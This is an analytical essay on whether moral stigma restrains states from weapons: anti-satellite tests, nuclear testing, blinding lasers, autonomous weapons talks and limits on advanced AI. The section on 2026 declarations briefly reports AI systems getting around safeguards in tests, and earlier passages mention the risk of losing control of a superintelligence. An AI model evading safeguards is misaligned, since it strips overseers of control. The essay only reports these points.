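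The United States said it had to destroy its satellite because the fuel on board was toxic, but the shot also showed that it could destroy satellites. India's prime minister announced the Indian test on television with evident pride, and officials stressed that they had chosen a low orbit so the debris would soon fall. China kept firing interceptors after 2007 but did not destroy another satellite, and it described some of the launches as missile defence tests.

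Other governments complained most about the anti-satellite tests that left long-lasting debris, which suggests they objected mainly to the debris rather than to the weapons. The United States and India chose low orbits for their tests, which also fits concern about debris. China had more reason of its own to be cautious as it put more satellites into space.

But fear of debris is only a partial explanation, because a government that tests bears only part of the damage. Suppose a test would do 20 units of harm to the world's satellites over the years, and the testing state owns a tenth of them. It would lose 2 units and could rationally ignore the other 18. Condemnation can make it take some of those 18 into account. So shame and fear of debris probably worked together, and there would have been much less reason for shame without the debris.

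Neither stopped Russia from destroying one of its own satellites in a missile test in 2021. The debris came close enough to the International Space Station that the crew, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Russia's government denied that there was any danger and accused the United States of hypocrisy.

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. That December 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same, while Russia and China voted against it. The pledge changed American rhetoric and testing policy, but the United States kept its interceptors and continued its research. It also gave up little, because it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite and had more satellites to protect than any other country. Its material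 interest was probably enough to explain the pledge, which was more an attempt to create a stigma than a response to one.

### Nuclear testing in late 2026

North Korea is the only country known to have conducted a full nuclear test since 1998. It has few allies whose support it could lose, and it tested six times between 2006 and 2017 despite repeated UN sanctions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now has 188 signatures, but it has never come into force because nine required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

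The American moratorium has been in doubt since 30 October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) points out that President Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, which are delivery systems, so it was unclear what testing "on an equal basis" would mean. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions (Madhani 2025).

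The administration has since moved closer to resuming nuclear tests, though so far mostly in its statements. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would return to testing, but not to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere, according to SpaceWar. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that in August he said suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing. In October the Arms Control Association still listed resumption as a threat, not as something that had happened.

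*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a US under-secretary of state, told a disarmament conference on 6 February that China had conducted nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. Most of the published details concern the alleged 2020 test. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China calls the charge groundless and says the United States wants a pretext for its own tests.

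Independent evidence is inconclusive. The CTBT's monitoring organisation recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said its network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far smaller, so their cause was uncertain. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Liang cites an estimate that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The network can be more sensitive near known test sites, but a careful government could still hope to escape detection.

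If the accusation is true, the stigma did not stop China from testing, but it probably influenced how China tested. DiNanno said that China concealed the explosions because it knew they broke its commitments. Secrecy also limits what a government can learn. According to the National Academies of Sciences report that Liang cites, tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons. So a state that cheats may gain less than it would from open testing, though much of this effect comes from having a treaty that outsiders can monitor.

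American restraint is also weak evidence of stigma, because the United States benefits from the halt and would have good reason not to test first even if it cared only about its military lead. It has maintained its warheads by experiment and simulation for more than thirty years (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). Jill Hruby, former head of the agency in charge of the warheads, thinks very small explosions would provide extra information but are not necessary for this work (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up.

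That reasoning assumes that rivals are not already testing. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues for American tests partly on the ground that Russia and China are already testing. Both countries deny it. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warning that any resumption would risk "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race". The phrase "on an equal basis" is at least the usual kind of excuse, since American officials say that others broke the rule first rather than that testing is acceptable in itself.

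The dispute also illustrates why a stigma needs a clear line. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as covering any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and allows itself "subcritical" experiments that stop short of one. A permitted experiment and a tiny forbidden explosion can look almost the same from a distance.

The two governments have begun to discuss this problem. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that the two countries were talking about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. The Chinese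 news site Guancha, covering the same report, added that the informal talks had also touched on test sites.

If China were testing secretly, proposing such visits would be risky unless it expected to control what the visitors saw. It would find the treaty's own inspectors harder to control. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November. They cannot carry out a real one until the treaty comes into force, and the United States and China are among the states preventing that.

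## Can stigma come before widespread use? The case of autonomous weapons

Poison gas, landmines and nuclear weapons had killed many people before campaigners persuaded governments to treat them as disgraceful. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to stigmatise them before they are widely used. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to demand a treaty. The campaign wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

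Armies should find a weapon easier to give up before they have built their plans around it. But people who campaign that early have few victims to show the public, and pictures of injured people greatly helped the campaign against landmines.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The campaigners cite the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people as their precedent. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held expert meetings on the subject from 1989. By 1995 the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable one.

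That October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They added it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a consensus-based convention under which governments failed to ban landmines the following year. China, Russia and the United States all joined the protocol, though the United States waited until 2009. Nobody has documented large-scale use of such lasers since.

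Stigma may well have been decisive for the United States. The Pentagon opposed a ban on blinding lasers until the summer of 1995, when members of Congress and groups such as Human Rights Watch were condemning the weapons. In September the defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the army's rifle laser.

But the United States gave up very little. Its soldiers could still disable an enemy by shooting him, and the protocol still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Generals also had a material reason to support the ban, since enemy lasers could have blinded their own soldiers.

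The ban was also easy to define, because it covers one device with one purpose. Autonomy, by contrast, is something engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes just by changing the software. American warships have carried one autonomous weapon since 1980, the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. Few people object to it, so a treaty has to separate the autonomous weapons governments accept from those they don't.

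Autonomy can also be worth much more than a blinding laser. Most drones depend on a radio link to a human operator, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, calls this link their critical weakness, because an enemy can jam it. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 80 per cent of the time while the link holds, and a drone that finds its own target hits 50 per cent of the time with or without a link. If the enemy jams a share *j* of the links, the autonomous drone does better when

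0.8(1 − *j*) < 0.5,

which means when *j* is above 37.5 per cent. An army that faces little jamming loses nothing by renouncing autonomy. If the enemy jams 70 per cent of links, 100 piloted drones hit 24 targets and 100 autonomous ones hit 50. So a government could sincerely support a ban in peacetime and regret it within months of going to war.

### The talks in Geneva

Members of the CCW agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so in May 2014. At their 2021 review conference, they agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty.

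In September 2026 the talks produced a non-binding consensus document, and human rights groups complained that it weakened protections for civilians (OECD, *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The next review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland and Belgium pressed hardest for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support, since according to Jurist the 98 include states that were only "open to" negotiating one.

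Russia objected from the first day, when a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he reports specific changes to the draft.

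| Time | What the draft asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument"; new rules only "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts |
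| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will governments decide whether to make it binding. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, still expects the work to identify weapons that the law forbids, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

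Pressure changed the timetable and some of the wording. An "instrument" by 2028 is more than the 2021 conference agreed to. The United States had suggested taking five years to settle a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were at least looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia was filibustering.

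Pressure did not get the United States or Russia to accept an obligation. According to Løvold, the majority made nearly all the concessions, and each one removed a possible limit on what an army could do. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

Russia fought hard over the word "negotiate", which is a little odd because under the consensus rule it could have agreed to negotiations and vetoed the result. Perhaps it feared that other governments might adopt a finished draft without it, in which case it expects even a treaty it never joins to put it at some disadvantage. But Løvold also reports talk that the Russian delegates had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

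### What China supports

In November 2026, China was among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. That is friendlier than the Russian or American position, but it doesn't commit China to any particular rule, so the common description of China as supporting a ban is only partly right.

In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The same year it proposed a very narrow definition of these weapons. A weapon would qualify only if it operated without human control for its whole mission, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. A ban based on that definition would barely restrict China, which could keep developing the drones other governments worry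 about.

China has also turned down broader commitments. According to BTW Media, it and the United States declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, calling the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be safer if all of them accepted limits, but each fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit its restraint.

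### The Pentagon's own rule

Stigma might influence states without a treaty. The first evidence to consider is Directive 3000.09, the American rule on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

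The campaign can't have caused this rule. Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban only two days earlier, and officials had been drafting the directive for many months. The directive's stated purpose, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". An army has good material reasons to avoid weapons that might shoot its own soldiers or start a war by accident.

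Ten years of campaigning seem to have changed the directive very little. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, the official in charge, Michael Horowitz, told reporters it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense (2023)). He also said "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had determined when the revision came out, because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense). But in its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the department calls itself "a transparent global leader" in responsible policy, so it did see some value in a good reputation.

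On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress feared he wanted to weaken the safeguards. A defence official replied that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require that, since it sets out how to approve weapons that choose their own targets. If the official was deliberately overstating human control, that suggests the Pentagon expects to lose something by openly defending machines that decide whom to kill.

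American spending shows much less restraint. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS reports that the request for the 2027 financial year was about $54 billion. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and by early December his officials were setting near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Much of this money will buy drones that people still control, but the command's name suggests that the US government does not consider the word "autonomous" disgraceful.

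### Human control of nuclear launch

The clearest commitments concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that humans would keep control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle.

In November 2026 Trump and Xi seem to have gone further. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. An autonomous drone attacking a trench is not a major operation, and whoever sent it would already have been "involved", so the understanding may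 not rule out any weapon that either country is building.

These promises are weak evidence of stigma, because leaders already have a strong reason to keep nuclear decisions away from software. A president who delegated the launch decision would risk the country on a malfunction. Leaders would probably show this restraint even without stigma, and the same governments dislike turning it into an international rule. In late 2025 a UN committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia both voted against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

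Congress may turn the American promise into law. A Senate bill described by NOTUS would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but doesn't define them.

### Companies that refuse

The stigma has had a more visible effect on some of the companies that make AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it promised not to design AI for weapons.

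Stigma was almost certainly decisive for Google, which wanted military business but needed skilled engineers who could easily find other jobs. It did not stop the programme, because other firms took over the work. Palantir built the software that became the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a permanent programme in March 2026. Google had dropped its promise about weapons in 2025.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 led to a much harsher response. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

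OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons, so even the replacement supplier felt it had to answer the objection.

Anthropic's position is only partial evidence of a stigma on autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable for them, an objection that better engineering could remove. He also accepted that they might one day be essential to national defence. The company's exceptions still left it free to help with targeting. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped American forces organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

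The government's response could make later refusals less effective. Other companies have now seen what might happen to them if they refuse. CSIS recommends that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from chief executives' decisions and from "reputational fallout". If the Pentagon did that, employees and customers would lose most of their influence over the software.

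### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Campaigners are losing the chance to act before autonomous weapons are widely used, though how fast depends on how those weapons are defined. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. A single strike by a small piloted drone can still require three to six people to carry out, but software that helps a drone navigate or recognise a target is already routine.

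CSIS is less consistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it warns that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Activists themselves say that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in only a few cases, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Fortune (2021) had already mentioned possible cases involving Azerbaijan and Israel.

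Technical difficulty explains the limited use so far at least as well as stigma does. Both armies in Ukraine are trying hard to make drones less dependent on operators, and Ukraine advertises its progress. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a person or a program guided a drone in its last seconds, so a government ashamed of using autonomous weapons could easily hide it.

In Gaza and Iran, AI has mostly helped choose targets that people then approve. Lagona's *A Race Without Rules* cites Israeli intelligence officers who told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that listed some 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name, enough to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a human approves the targets.

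A norm that merely requires a human decision is easy to satisfy. Bot Mutiny cites media reports, via the Guardian, that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At 20 seconds each, six officers could approve them all. At ten minutes each, the military would need about 167. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but only the second gives that person much chance of noticing a mistake. In the first days of the Iran war, American forces hit a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site.

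Speed could also make a strong stigma on "killer robots" counterproductive. Governments can avoid the label by having an officer give final approval, even if the officer approves nearly everything. Many participants in UN discussions in 2026 warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### Why the landmine strategy may not transfer

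Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, predicted some of these difficulties in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They argue that the campaign copied its strategy from the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, although the problem is different. People can photograph, count and destroy landmines, but autonomy is a function that the same drone may have one day and not the next.

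Rosert and Sauer also think the campaign relied too much on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. That was a strong argument against landmines, which will never be able to make that distinction. Software might eventually be able to, and if it made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, the argument would favour autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer would rather campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity however accurate it is. They also recommend calling for a general duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

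The dignity argument holds up better, but it may persuade fewer people, since the public usually reacts to injuries more than to principles. A duty of control would not require defining the weapon, but governments would have to agree on how much control is enough, and the 20-second checks show how little an army might accept. The definition is also changing. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) attributes a gap in American policy to disagreement over what "autonomous weapon" means. CSIS wants the definition to include targeting software as well as drones. A ban would have to stop more existing practice under a wider definition, and would stop almost nothing under one as narrow as China's.

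Campaigners reply that the consensus rule is the main obstacle. After the 2021 conference, Amnesty proposed a separate process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Løvold now says serious governments will have to look elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably negotiate one outside the CCW, but that would remove only the Russian and American vetoes. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined the earlier treaties that were made without the largest military powers. Bot Mutiny reports that all four were among the countries that resisted a binding law on autonomous weapons in November, as did South Korea and Turkey. If they stayed out of a new treaty, it would have few close American allies as members to press the United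 States for restraint.

Ukraine would be the most informative member. It was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, even though Russian jamming gives it one of the strongest reasons to want autonomous drones. If it accepted a rule that stopped it from using drones its commanders wanted, while Russia remained free to use them, that would be much better evidence of stigma than the signatures of 90 countries at peace.

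## What the historical cases imply for advanced AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit what armies do with AI. Some campaigners want governments to go further and stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task, because they fear nobody could control it. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, so a limit would achieve little unless both governments accepted it.

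In the earlier cases, stigma mostly influenced what states said about a weapon and whether they used it. It seldom stopped a great power from researching or keeping a weapon it valued. Campaigners for a halt to AI are asking for this rarer kind of restraint, and for a technology that also earns money.

### The hope for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral disgust could slow AI more than regulation would. He expects this disgust to come from the harms of ordinary AI, such as mass unemployment, sexual chatbots and attacks by criminals. He thinks that if the public came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends and status, and many would move to other well-paid computing jobs. He also expects that investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI. Miller says he is quite unsure whether such a backlash could work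 worldwide.

Stigma has worked through employees before, as when Google dropped a Pentagon contract in 2018. It might work better on AI than on most weapons because private firms build the leading systems. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Campaigners could therefore slow AI without persuading a president.

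But the backlash would probably affect some developers much more than others. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace lists the common objection that criticism discourages the most careful companies and leaves the field to reckless ones. The same could happen between countries, since American researchers would probably hear more of the criticism than Chinese ones.

Anger about jobs or chatbots might also lead a government to regulate chatbots but leave the most capable systems alone. Opponents of the neutron bomb similarly kept one warhead out of Europe while more destructive ones stayed.

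### Technologies that countries have turned down

Katja Grace disputes that countries inevitably develop every valuable technology. She lists many that they have slowed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that these may just not be useful, as realists say about gas.

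AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, uses a stricter standard in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes anyone who held back out of fear for their own safety, so the standard is close to the test for decisive stigma.

Genetic modification of babies probably meets this standard. Grace thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any pursue it, even without explicit coordination. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited babies' genes, so its government will punish its own researchers for work that much of the world considers wrong. But edited children would take decades to grow up, so a country that waits can catch up later, while leaders who fear that a rival will have much better AI next year have less time to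 wait.

Advocates of a halt to AI also cite weapons bans. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* by pointing out that governments have banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear treaties without becoming totalitarian. That is a good answer, but the same precedents are weaker evidence that great powers would agree to a halt, because strong armies had limited use for gas and the nuclear treaties let the great powers keep their weapons.

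### How AI compares with earlier weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with earlier weapons on eight features and concludes that most of these features make AI harder to limit. The table follows the paper's November 2026 revision.

| Feature | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
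| Motives for development | Mainly military, beside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, beside civilian power | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspectors visit chemical sites; no system for biological weapons | Observable materials | Difficult; large computing sites partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixture of stigma and prestige | Low, because AI brings prestige |
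| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for leading systems, lower for copying them |
| Time available to agree on limits | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Every rating is Dasdan's own judgement. Some of the weapons ratings rest on solid facts, such as the dates of treaties and the lack of inspections for biological weapons. The AI column has much less evidence behind it, and Dasdan calls its last entry a conjecture.

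The rating for reputation matters most here. If leading in AI brings a country admiration, the social cost of building it is negative, and campaigners have to cancel the prestige before they can create any stigma. Suppose a more capable system is worth 30 to a government and has a material cost of 7, while prestige adds 5. Replacing the prestige with a stigma of 5 doesn't change the decision, because the government still gains 18. But suppose its leaders come to fear losing control of the system, and the material cost rises to 28. They would still build it with the prestige, since 30 + 5 is more than 28, but not with the stigma, since 30 is less than 28 + 5. So stigma could be decisive, but only after fear had raised the material cost close to the system's value.

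Prestige can also fade. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and that the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to gas warfare in the First World War. A disaster might damage AI's prestige in a similar way. The history of gas is a little more encouraging, because the 1899 ban on gas shells came before the war. But governments thought they were giving up nothing by agreeing to that ban, and they are unlikely to see a limit on AI the same way.

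Dasdan considers the overlap between civilian and military AI the most important obstacle. A government that gave up gas shells could keep its chemical industry, but one that stopped developing more capable AI would lose business as well as weapons. The rating of "none" for substitutes seems too strong, though, if the aim is only to prevent superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that several narrower systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of a general-purpose system.

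The scope of a ban is also hard to define. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, whereas researchers have no comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm. One proposal is to cap the computation that developers use to train a system. Inspectors could partly check this because leading systems need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

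But a cap on computation becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with less of it. The book's website concedes that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on an ordinary laptop, unless governments also restrict research into better chips and methods. Outsiders would struggle to monitor such research, as they did with the secret Soviet biological programme.

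A rival may also suspect that a limit is meant to hold it back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. By one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If the United States proposed a limit on AI while it was ahead, China would have similar grounds for suspicion, even if American leaders sincerely feared the technology.

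### Restraint out of self-interest

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China could hold back from building superintelligence even without moral objections to it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, a rival might attack the data centres before the system is ready. The winner might also lose control of a system stronger than any army, or a few people who controlled it might take over the country. Each danger gives a government a selfish reason to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

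They call this situation a trust dilemma. In one, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Their illustrative payoffs for one government are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above about 11 per cent, so a government would need very little trust in its rival.

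This result depends on the value of racing alone, set here at 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would hold back only if *p* were above 50 per cent. If it valued it at 12, it would race whatever it expected the rival to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which Dasdan considers plausible for AI but does not claim to have proved.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

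Even a weak stigma could help in a trust dilemma. When racing alone is worth 9, a stigma that takes 0.5 off the value of racing lowers the trust a government needs from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. Katzke and Futerman mention a similar measure, a public promise that would damage a government's credibility or bring other social consequences if broken. They consider this a relatively weak commitment and put more hope in verification.

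Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Dasdan thinks the two are inseparable. So far Dasdan seems closer to the truth, since companies sell the same general-purpose systems to businesses and armies. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about a later, much larger project under government control.

### Declarations in 2026

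Governments have expressed concern about AI before and then turned to other topics. Chesterman recalls that a 2023 summit in Britain focused on AI safety, while the 2025 meeting focused on "AI Action", and many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025.

The concern returned in 2026, when Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The signatories wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among them. Three days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin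 Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries, with the United States and China absent.

American AI executives made a milder promise after a White House meeting at the end of the month. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the agreement they signed as "morally binding". If it binds them only morally, the main penalty for breaking it is disgrace. The White House apparently preferred that to a law, so the meeting is weak evidence that pressure had changed American policy.

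On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting in Paris hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories promise to work on common testing methods, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, but they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

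Early reports named six signatory countries, including France, Canada and Norway. Government.nl lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three may have signed later, since Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* says the declaration remains open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so his government was at least willing to listen.

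Most of the governments that signed the declaration had selfish reasons to sign, because their countries are exposed to AI that foreign companies build and would gain if those companies had to test it more thoroughly. The companies gave up little because they can still decide what is appropriate. So far the declaration has changed only rhetoric, though it may eventually make secrecy about accidents embarrassing.

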